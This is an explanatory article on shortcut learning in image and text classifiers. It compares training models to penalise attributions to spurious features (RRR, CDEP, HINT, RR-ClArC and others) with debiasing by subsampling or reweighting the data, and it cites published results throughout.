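# Does training models on their own explanations reduce reliance on spurious correlations, and how does it compare with fixing the data?

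## What is a spurious correlation, and how can we tell whether a model relies on one?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "benign" or "malignant" to a photograph of a mole. Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs. This procedure does not specify which features of the input the classifier should use. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people later use the classifier. If the classifier relies on such a feature, that feature is called a shortcut. The core feature is the one that defines the label and should decide the prediction.

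*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases of models relying on spurious correlations. One network recognised cows well on grassland but poorly elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using that hospital's rate of the disease. An older name for the problem is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces.

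Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes these two origins and adds that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the core feature.

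One common remedy penalizes the model during training when an explanation attributes its prediction to the shortcut. Another changes the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Judging either remedy requires measuring how much the model relies on the shortcut, and ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of that.

### A thousand photographs

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 face photographs, half of the people are smiling, and a classifier must tell which. Every photograph has a watermark in the corner, which is bold on 490 of the 500 smiling faces and 10 of the 500 unsmiling ones, and faint on the rest. The watermark and the proportions come from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), which compares correction methods.

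A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Here there are four. A classifier that ignores the face and answers "smiling" whenever the watermark is bold performs as follows:

| Group | Images | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, bold watermark | 490 | smiling | 100% |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | not smiling | 0% |
| Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | smiling | 0% |
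| Not smiling, faint watermark | 490 | not smiling | 100% |

The model's overall accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Its average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies, is 50%, the same as coin-flipping would give. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%.

By contrast, a classifier that looks only at the mouth and errs on 5% of the images in every group scores 95% on all three measures. Anyone choosing between the two by overall accuracy would pick the watermark detector.

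Trained networks come close to this extreme case. Delzer and Bender also built a synthetic dataset called Squares, in which the brightness of a small square defines the class and the brightness of the background correlates with the class in the same 490/10/10/490 proportions. Their network reached 97.5% overall accuracy on validation images, 49.7% average group accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy.

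### Why standard training ends in the shortcut

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the example, the 20 exceptional photographs make up 2% of the terms in that average. A large network can also memorise them. On Squares, the network classified every training image in all four groups correctly but still failed on new images from the small groups.

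That explains why the shortcut is good enough, but not why models so often learn it when the core feature would work as well. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. They joined pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 above a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck for the other. Either half predicts the label, but four standard image networks used only the digit, and swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their outputs.

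Networks can prefer a simple feature even when relying on it lowers their accuracy. The same researchers built a synthetic dataset with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones that each allowed 100%. Their networks used the simple feature and reached only about 95%, although the same number of examples was enough to learn the complex features once the simple one was removed. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) reports a related pattern on real photographs. The trained networks depended on only a few directions in the input space, though this alone does not show that those directions encode the background.

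How much data would tip the balance? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits for each of the N training examples because its predictions are imperfect, so the total is L + N × D. The core rule is longer to write down but predicts better. It becomes the cheaper choice once

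N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

In their experiments on coloured digits, the switching points this account predicts correlated at 0.976 with those of real networks. If the shortcut and the core feature both always agree with the label, the denominator is zero and no amount of data causes a switch.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) trained networks on two-part images with a simple spurious half and a complex core half. When the spurious half always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. When it matched 99% or 95% of the time, the networks learned the core feature well enough that it could be decoded from them with high accuracy. So a few exceptions can be enough for a network to learn the core feature, and a network that relies on the watermark may still carry usable information about the mouth.

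### Why an ordinary validation set does not reveal it

Developers normally check a model on a validation set, a random part of the data that they keep out of training. This set contains the same spurious correlation as the rest of the data, so a model that relies on the correlation can still score well. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which a network had to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location, and any of these rules would pass a test drawn from the same source. It had learned location, but this became clear only when the researchers moved the objects around and its accuracy fell to chance.

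Measuring accuracy for each group would expose the problem, but it requires someone to know the spurious feature and label it. It also requires enough examples that break the correlation. Delzer and Bender put 200 of their 1,000 images in the validation set, which left two in each small group, so worst-group accuracy could hardly be anything but 0%, 50% or 100%.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy persists in larger datasets. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained standard networks on two image tasks. Average accuracy was 97.3% on bird photographs and 94.8% on celebrity faces, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively.

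### What an explanation is

An explanation, also called an attribution, is a computed score of how much each part of the input, or each internal concept, contributed to a prediction. Three kinds come up repeatedly.

Input gradients are the most direct kind of explanation. For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the predicted probability would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used input gradients because they take little computation and describe the decision boundary near the example. They also point out that gradients can be uninformatively small far from that boundary. A two-class network commonly turns an internal score z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the gradient of p is the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor shrinks as the network becomes more confident, from 0.25 at p =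 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap by taking the grids of activity in a late layer of an image network, weighting each grid by how strongly the class score responds to it, adding them up and enlarging the result to cover the image. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) applied Grad-CAM to a skin-cancer classifier and found that the heatmaps marked coloured patches beside the lesion as important.

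Many networks, including the ones behind language models, compute attention weights, which set how much the network draws from each word or image region at each step. People often read these weights as importance. Rieger and colleagues caution that attention is often not the same as explanation. A weight measures how much information the network took from a position, but later layers may discard that information.

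Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models that demonstrably relied on a planted artefact and tested whether explanations revealed it. The explanations failed to reveal the artefact when the user did not know what to look for, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that did not use it.

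### Three things "removed" can mean

When researchers report that they have removed a shortcut, they may mean any of three things.

- Clean explanation: the explanation no longer points at the watermark.
- Stable prediction: the answer stays the same when only the watermark changes.
- Group accuracy: the model does better on the groups where the watermark misleads, here the 20 exceptions.

To test whether a prediction is stable, researchers use counterfactual examples, which are inputs edited to change one feature and keep the rest the same. They also shuffle the feature's values across the test images and measure the drop in accuracy, as Shah and colleagues and Marty and colleagues did. Shuffling the watermarks would lower the watermark detector's accuracy from 98% to 50%.

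A model's prediction can depend on a spurious feature even when its explanation gives that feature almost no weight. Suppose the detector gives a probability of 0.999 to every bold watermark and 0.001 to every faint one. The gradient on the watermark is then close to zero in every photograph, yet exchanging a bold watermark for a faint one flips the answer. A heatmap rescaled to its own brightest point would still highlight the watermark despite these small gradients. Conversely, Adebayo and colleagues found attributions that implicated features the model did not use.

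A model can pass both tests and still have poor group accuracy. A classifier that answers "smiling" to every photograph has a gradient of zero everywhere and never reacts to the watermark, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. More realistically, a model might stop using the watermark but rely on another feature that accompanies it, such as a tint in the photograph, and still misjudge the same 20 faces.

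Group accuracy can rise while a model's predictions still depend on the shortcut. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied skin-lesion images in which coloured patches appear beside many benign lesions and no malignant ones. They trained one classifier on the original images and another on copies with the patches painted over. On the ordinary test set, the two had similar sensitivity (the share of cancers caught), at 0.902 for the first and 0.868 for the second. When the researchers pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, the first classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191 and the second's from 0.839 to 0.512. The second did far better where the patch misleads, but adding patches still changed its prediction on 33.5% of the images.

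Editing tests come closest to measuring reliance, but an edit can introduce other changes. Nauta and colleagues checked whether their patches had covered something important by painting skin over the same areas, and saw no comparable drop. They suspect that the retrained classifier, which was trained without patches, was reacting to something unfamiliar, which would be a different fault from having learned that patches mean "benign".

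### The test sets that recur

The simplest test sets add a feature that reveals the label to images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Decoy-MNIST, by Ross and colleagues, places a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on the test images of plain MNIST. The several versions of Colored MNIST all tie the digit's colour to the label. Marty and colleagues use one in which the task is to tell small digits from large.

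In the Waterbirds dataset, a model must classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues made the images by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images. The validation set is deliberately more balanced than the training set, an advantage that most real projects would lack.

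The CelebA hair-colour task is to classify hair in celebrity photographs as blond or dark. The spurious feature is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Gender is harder for a model to learn than a watermark because the model has to combine cues such as beard, make-up and hairstyle. In Delzer and Bender's 1,000-image version, worst-group accuracy on test images was 38.2%, compared with 1.8% on Squares, as expected from simplicity bias.

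Two of the datasets are medical. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with and without breast-cancer metastases, taken at several hospitals whose images differ in colour. Delzer and Bender used images from two of the hospitals and correlated hospital with diagnosis in the 490/10/10/490 pattern. Their network scored 99.0% on validation images but 55.3% on a balanced test set.

The other is the skin-lesion collection of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the source of the coloured patches. Nauta and colleagues found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. One of the four groups, malignant images with patches, is therefore empty, and researchers can measure accuracy on it only if they first paste patches into malignant images.

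## How is a model trained on its own explanations?

Explanation regularisation adds a term to the training loss that grows when a model's explanation differs from what people think should matter. People usually record that judgement in a mask, which marks parts of an input as relevant or irrelevant. For the face photographs, someone would mark the corner with the watermark as irrelevant. At each training step, the computer calculates a prediction and an explanation of it, then changes the network's weights to reduce both the prediction error and the marked corner's importance in the explanation.

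The idea predates today's networks. In 2007, Omar Zaidan and colleagues used people's reasons for their labels to train an earlier kind of text classifier, as Rieger and colleagues note. Ross and colleagues then applied the idea to neural networks through input gradients. Later papers call their method RRR, after the title *Right for the Right Reasons*, and often compare new methods with it.

### The loss, term by term

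The RRR loss has three terms:

loss = label loss + λ₁ × explanation penalty + λ₂ × weight decay

The label loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Weight decay is the sum of the squared weights, a common addition that keeps them small. The explanation penalty is the new part:

Σ_n Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk )²

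Here x_nd is one part of one example, such as pixel d of photograph n, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k. The mask A_nd is 1 for each irrelevant pixel and 0 elsewhere. The formula sums the squared gradients at the marked pixels. An unmarked photograph adds nothing to the sum, so people can mark just part of the dataset.

Suppose a simple network computes its score for "smiling" as z = 3 × watermark + 0.5 × mouth. The gradient of z with respect to the watermark is 3, and for a confident prediction the penalty is about 9. Reducing the watermark's weight to 1 would cut the penalty to about 1, but it would make the predictions less confident and so raise the label loss. Training can offset that increase by raising the weight on the mouth, which carries no penalty.

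The figure of 9 is approximate because the penalty uses the logarithms of the probabilities, summed over the classes. With two classes, the gradient of that sum is the gradient of z multiplied by (1 − 2p). At p = 0.999 this factor is −0.998, compared with 0.001 for the plain probability. The logarithmic version therefore still penalizes a very confident network for relying on a watermark. This penalty vanishes at p = 0.5, where the network is undecided. Ross and colleagues report that the logarithmic version worked best in practice.

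They also chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge them on relevant ones, because even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows the right size in advance. They left the marked pixels in the images because human masks can be imprecise, and deleting pixels would make any marking error irreversible.

The last setting to choose is λ₁, the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing it until the weighted penalty is about as large as the label loss. In their tests, a λ₁ ten times higher or lower than this made little difference, but when it was far larger, the penalty overwhelmed the label loss and the network did no better than chance. Accuracy on validation data with the same spurious correlation can't be used to choose λ₁, because it would be highest with no penalty.

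The value does not carry over between tasks. They mostly used 1,000, but Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, tuned RRR on several datasets and networks and ended up with values from 0.05 to 5 million.

### What the penalty achieved

The first test used images of 5 by 5 pixels that two rules could classify equally well. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours; in the other class, neither was true. The network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top-middle rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training batch included some marked images.

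Another test combined four measurements of iris flowers with 30 unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. The average test accuracy of a normally trained network fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with a penalty for relying on those measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

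On Decoy-MNIST, where the grey squares had cut test accuracy to 55%, masks over the squares restored it to about 96%, the network's accuracy on ordinary digits. The method worked well in these tests, but the conditions suited it. The researchers had planted each shortcut themselves in known pixels or columns, and the masks covered it exactly.

### A series of models without masks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for cases where nobody knows what to mark. It builds the masks from the network's own explanations:

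1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. In each training example, mark every input part whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. This usually selects 2–5% of them.
3. Train another network with a penalty on the marked parts.
4. Add that network's own strongest input parts to the mask and repeat, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

This produces a series of models, each trained to avoid the rules that earlier ones learned. A person who knows the subject then inspects the models and picks one.

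On the tiny images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top-middle pixels, and the third could only guess because no other rule existed. On Decoy-MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although by the last round some explanations pointed at the grey squares again. On the flower and tumour data, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. A developer who chose a network by its accuracy on data like the training set could easily pick the first one, so the expert's inspection is essential. Results were less encouraging on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where test accuracy was unstable from round to round.

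### The case for using explanations

Labels give a network the right answers but not the reasons for them. If a shortcut and the core feature both fit all the labels, a model may fail on new data "no matter how well it is tuned", as Ross and colleagues put it, and more data of the same kind does not help. A mask helps because it adds a fact that the labels lack, which is that the marked patch has nothing to do with cancer. A dermatologist already knows this, and may be able to mark patches far more easily than find photographs of malignant lesions with patches beside them.

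*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument about systems that answer questions about pictures. In the question "What color are the bananas?", the words "color" and "bananas" are identical each time they occur, and the answer is usually "yellow", so a model can often answer correctly from the words alone. To learn to recognise the colour from the picture, it would have to handle every way a banana can look. Standard training does not steer it towards this harder method.

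Some evidence suggests that masks can replace a great deal of data. With everything except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network for the tiny images reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking everything except the top-middle pixels also helped. Marking only the shortcut provides less information than marking everything except the relevant pixels. When the researchers marked only the corners, which is the usual situation when someone has spotted a shortcut, accuracy was lower than without masks until the training set was large enough.

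The argument depends on people's explanations being right. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased explanations produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels do.

### Penalising groups of pixels

RRR treats each pixel separately, but some shortcuts are not tied to particular pixels. Suppose every handwritten 3 is red and every 7 is blue. The colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so a mask over one also covers the other.

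Rieger and colleagues designed contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP) partly for such cases. Someone chooses a group of input parts, such as the pixels of a patch. At every layer, the method splits the network's signal into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that holds everything else. At the output, β is the group's importance score. The penalty is the absolute difference between the score, rescaled to a probability, and a target chosen by people:

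loss = label loss + λ × Σ | β(group) − target |

To discourage the use of colour, the researchers sampled single pixels and penalised their individual contributions. A single pixel carries colour but no shape, so the network could still use pixels in combination to recognise shapes. They then tested on digits with inverted colours. A standard network and RRR both scored 0.2%, while CDEP scored 31.0%. Guessing would give 10%. CDEP did reduce reliance on colour, but a network that had stopped using colour altogether should score far higher. On Decoy-MNIST, where location is enough to identify the shortcut, RRR scored slightly higher than CDEP (99.0% against 97.2%).

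A program made the masks for the skin-lesion images by dividing each image into regions and marking those whose colour differed strongly from typical white skin. This identified most of the coloured patches. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 with standard training, 0.88 when patched images were left out of the training data, and 0.89 with CDEP. RRR scored 0.75, but memory limits had forced the researchers to train it in small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings. The test could not cover malignant lesions with patches, because the dataset had none.

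CDEP also worked on text. The researchers inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, and tested on reviews without the inserted words. CDEP raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%. When the inserted words were "he" and "she", it raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0%.

The target for a feature's importance need not be zero. In a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the researchers used CDEP to make the network rely more on race, so that it could learn how the other features differ between groups. The share of Black defendants whom the network wrongly flagged fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the network had lowered the share for Black defendants only to 44%.

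### Raising the weight of relevant regions

Photographs of everyday scenes contain too many irrelevant things to list, so it is easier to ask people what they looked at. To build one existing dataset of human attention maps, researchers showed people a blurred picture and a question, and let them sharpen parts of the picture until they could answer.

Selvaraju and colleagues used these maps in a method called HINT. An object detector first divides the picture into regions. Each region gets a human score, based on how much of the human attention falls inside it compared with outside. It also gets a network score α, which is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, summed over those features. The two scales are not comparable, so HINT compares only the rankings. For every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people, it adds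 the difference between the two network scores:

loss = Σ over misordered pairs | α_r′ − α_r | + λ × label loss

If people rank the bananas above the market stall, but the network's scores are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.7 for the stall, this pair adds the difference, 0.5, to the loss.

HINT was tested on VQA-CP, a question-answering dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. For example, "tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport…" questions in training, and "volleyball" in the test. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%, using human maps for about 6% of the data. The network's explanations still matched the human maps only weakly. On a related dataset, their rank correlation with the maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Later experiments have cast doubt on whether the human maps caused the gain in accuracy.

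Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a network can look at the right region and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, it may answer "hot dog" because of the banana, since hot dogs are the more common answer in training. Their method, SCR, has two added losses. The first picks out a small set I of probably relevant objects and requires at least one of them to matter more to the correct answer than anything outside the set. With S(a, v) as the gradient-based sensitivity of answer a to object v, it is

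L_infl = min over i in I of Σ_j max( S(correct, v_j) − S(correct, v_i), 0 ),

where j runs over the objects outside I. The second takes the object v* that came out on top and up to five wrong answers that the network ranked above the correct one:

L_crit = Σ_a w(a) × ( S(a, v*) − S(correct, v*) )

This makes the banana count less towards "hot dog" and more towards "banana". The weight w(a) is small for near-synonyms, so the penalty for confusing "cow" with "cattle" is small.

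SCR scored 49.1% on VQA-CP with human attention maps and 49.5% with objects taken from people's written explanations. Wu and Mooney also tried a version that took its objects from the nouns in the question and answer. It needed no extra annotation and scored 48.5%, so human explanations added at most one percentage point to SCR's accuracy.

### Highlighted words

In text, the equivalent of a mask is a rationale, a marking of the words that justify the label. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, describe the general recipe as

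loss = label loss + λ × Φ(model's word scores, human rationale),

where Φ measures disagreement. The word scores can be attention weights, or input times gradient, which multiplies each word's internal representation by the gradient on it. For Φ, researchers have used squared differences, absolute differences and several others. One option, the order loss, asks only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked word:

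Φ_order = Σ over marked words ( min( score / highest unmarked score − 1, 0 ) )²

This is more forgiving when people have marked some words by mistake.

People can annotate each text separately, which is expensive, or write a single list of words and apply it to the whole dataset. For instance, they could list names for ethnic groups that a hate-speech classifier should disregard in every post.

The penalty's effect can depend on which kind of score it acts on. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied their ranking loss to attention weights instead of gradients, accuracy on VQA-CP was 39.37%, no better than without the loss. Later layers can discard what attention passes on. When the researchers hid image regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed, the changes had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with attention, compared with 0.48 with gradients.

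Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, had more success. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the human explanation mentions the dog, swimming and sleeping. They spread a total weight of 1 equally over such words to get a target d_i for each word i, and penalised the squared distance from the attention weights a_hi, averaged over H attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights):

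loss = label loss + (λ / H) × Σ_h Σ_i ( a_hi − d_i )²

Averaged over 25 runs, accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on ordinary test data and from 56.83% to 58.42% on HANS, a test set built so that common shortcuts fail. Accuracy did not improve on a third, very difficult set. As a control, the researchers shuffled the targets among the words of each sentence, and accuracy on the ordinary test fell to 89.50%, below that of standard training. So the content of the explanations helped here, but only a little. The researchers supervised the last attention layer, which worked better than supervising earlier ones. This fits the earlier finding, since fewer layers follow that could bypass the supervised attention.

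### Shortcuts that have no location

A mask can mark a patch or a word, but it can't isolate a colour cast, because the cast covers the whole image and marking it would mark everything else too. A concept vector is a direction in the network's internal activations that stands for something like "watermark present" or "image too bright", so it can, in principle, represent both kinds of feature.

Dreyer and colleagues use concept vectors in a method called RR-ClArC. Someone first labels a set of images according to whether the artefact is present (t = 1) or absent (t = 0). The network processes these images, and the researchers record its activations a(x) at one late layer. The concept vector is

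h = Σ ( a(x) − ā ) × ( t − t̄ ),

where the bars denote averages. Apart from its length, this is the average activation with the artefact minus the average activation without it.

The more common approach is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and use its weights as the direction, but these weights can point the wrong way. For example, in a layer with two neurons, the first might respond to both the watermark and the lighting, and the second only to the lighting. A classifier detects watermarks best by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, which cancels out the lighting and gives the direction (1, −1). But adding a watermark to a photograph changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0).

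Dreyer and colleagues measured this by adding an artefact to images and observing how the activations changed. In one standard network, their vectors had a similarity of over 0.9 to the average change, while vectors from trained classifiers stayed below 0.6. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls the first kind pattern vectors and the second filter vectors, and reports that correcting with pattern vectors reduced sensitivity to the artefact most.

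RR-ClArC then trains the layers above the chosen one with an extra loss, the squared dot product of the concept vector and the gradient of the output f with respect to the activations:

L_RR = ( ∇_a f(a(x)) · h )²

The dot product measures how much the output would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the artefact. In the two-neuron example, suppose the gradient is (2, 2). With the true direction (1, 0), the dot product is 2 and the loss is 4. With the classifier's direction (1, −1), the dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the loss is 0, even though the output still depends on the watermark.

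In one of their tests, a network had to estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray. The researchers brightened some of the training images from one age group. When they brightened all the test images, one network's accuracy fell to 49.8%. RRR, with a mask over the entire image, did not change this, but RR-ClArC raised accuracy to 77.7%, close to the 78.8% on normal images.

Researchers can also apply the method to a single class. In one experiment, a model had learned to use timestamps in photographs as a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish. The researchers penalised the timestamp direction for that class only, because similar features are legitimately useful for recognising the class "digital clock".

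If the network represents the artefact and something useful in overlapping directions, a concept-vector penalty suppresses both. The layers below the vector must stay frozen during the correction, or the direction would shift. Dreyer and colleagues leave open how to choose the best layer.

### What the methods cost

Training requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If the loss already contains a gradient, as in RRR, the computer has to differentiate twice and store the intermediate results. Dreyer and colleagues found that RRR increased training time by 73% for one common image network. RR-ClArC increased it by 20%, because it differentiates only through the upper layers. For EfficientNet, a more recent design, RRR increased training time by 750% on average.

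CDEP avoids the double differentiation because it computes its scores during the forward pass. It was still slower than RRR when Rieger and colleagues measured both on Decoy-MNIST. One pass through the data took 4.7 seconds with standard training, 11.2 with RRR and 17.1 with CDEP, which also used the most memory. They describe CDEP as often far faster than gradient methods and say it uses far less memory, but this advantage appears when developers freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few.

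| Method | What people provide | What it can target | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | A mask for some examples, or a rule that generates masks | Features with a known location | Double differentiation through the whole network |
| CDEP | Groups of input parts with target scores | Located features, and some properties of single pixels such as colour | A longer forward pass |
| HINT, SCR | Maps or lists of relevant objects | Neglect of the relevant regions, whatever the shortcut | Double differentiation from the region features upwards |
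| Attention penalty | Highlighted words | Neglect of the relevant words | Very little |
| RR-ClArC | A yes/no artefact label for a set of examples | Anything with a consistent direction in the activations | Double differentiation through the upper layers |

Apart from HINT, SCR and the attention penalty, these methods target only shortcuts that someone has already noticed. Rieger and colleagues saw that rulers appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant skin-lesion images and 5% of the benign ones. Both their corrected and uncorrected networks had learned to use the rulers.

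### Concepts and teachers in place of masks

In *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) use concept vectors to pull the network towards relevant concepts rather than push it away from a shortcut, so nobody has to identify the shortcut. They trained networks to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The relevant concept was the microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of the disease.

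They pasted microaneurysms from a few annotated images onto healthy retinas, and healthy tissue onto others, so that the examples differed only in whether they contained microaneurysms. They computed concept vectors from 128 such pairs. The added loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the network's activations and their projection onto the space spanned by the concept vectors, so it is zero when the activations lie entirely within that space. This constrains what the network represents, but not how later layers use it.

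The researchers planted markers in the training images that revealed the diagnosis, and swapped them in the test images. The method barely helped when they tuned it on validation data with the same markers, a difficulty Ross and colleagues had foreseen. With settings taken from an artificial dataset instead, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes) rose from 43.7% to 65.7% in one network design and from 18.0% to 49.1% in another. However, the second network dropped from 79.7% to 66.3% on images without markers. In ResNet152, the largest network, balanced accuracy rose only from 14.6% to 16.8%. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own.

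Corbetta and colleagues also tested on five retina datasets from other sources, without planted markers. Average accuracy on these rose from 57.2% to 58.3% (guessing gives 50%), while accuracy on the original source fell from 96.8% to 94.7%. Vectors from a trained classifier worked best on the retina images, contrary to the results with RR-ClArC. Corbetta and colleagues suggest that a direction that separates concepts well may be more useful for this kind of training than one that describes them accurately.

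Another option is to copy the explanations of a model that does not use the shortcut. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, object that mask penalties need masks, require unbiased data for tuning the strength, and fail when the shortcut lies on the object itself. They train a student network to match a teacher's heatmaps. The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the inputs that contributed to it. With g_T and g_S as the two heatmaps, the loss is

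‖ g_T − g_S ‖ / √( ‖ g_T ‖ × ‖ g_S ‖ ),

where ‖ ‖ is the sum of absolute values. The student needs no label loss at all.

They tested this on coloured digits in which colour matched the label in every training image. When they swapped the colours in the test images, a standard network scored 0.18% and the student scored 98.3%. A student that copied only the teacher's answers scored 87.3%. In a second experiment, they pasted objects onto scenes that revealed the label. With the scenes swapped, the student scored 69.2% and a standard network scored 9.8%. RRR scored 11.5%, but it also scored only 29.1% with the familiar scenes, so it had probably failed to train properly.

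In both experiments, Bassi and colleagues trained the student only on biased images, but they had trained the teacher on randomly coloured digits in the first and on objects against random-noise backgrounds in the second.

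## How can changing the training data remove a spurious correlation?

Data-centric debiasing changes which examples a network trains on, or how much each one counts, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Developers don't need masks, but for most of these methods they need to know which group each example belongs to.

### Balancing the thousand photographs

In the set of watermarked faces, the four groups contain 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. To subsample, a developer keeps all 10 images in each small group and a random 10 from each large one, but loses the other 960 images. In the remaining 40, half of the bold watermarks are on smiling faces and half are on unsmiling ones, so a model that relied only on the watermark would classify faces as smiling or unsmiling correctly only half the time.

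Reweighting keeps every image and multiplies its loss by a weight. If the weight is 1 divided by the size of the image's group, all four groups count equally. Each of the 20 exceptions then counts as much as 49 ordinary images. Drawing every training batch equally from the four groups has the same effect on average.

A weighted dataset holds less information than its size suggests. Its effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

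(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 4² / (2 × 490 × (1/490)² + 2 × 10 × (1/10)²) = 16 / 0.204 ≈ 78.

The result is so low because the 20 exceptions carry half of the total weight. Adding more ordinary photographs could never raise it above 80, while adding 10 more exceptions to each small group would nearly double it.

### Why reweighting can leave the shortcut in place

After reweighting, a network that uses the watermark should incur a high loss from its errors on the exceptions. But a large network can avoid those errors by memorising the exceptions through details that don't carry over to new images.

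Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different sizes on CelebA, weighting each group equally. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors but misclassified over 60% of their worst group in testing.

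The researchers argue that training favours whichever solution requires less memorisation. Suppose the mouth is ambiguous in 5% of the 1,000 photographs. A network that uses the mouth must memorise 50 images, while one that uses the watermark must memorise only the 20 exceptions. Reweighting does not change these counts, but subsampling leaves only 40 images, of which a network that uses the mouth must memorise about 2 and one that uses the watermark must memorise 20.

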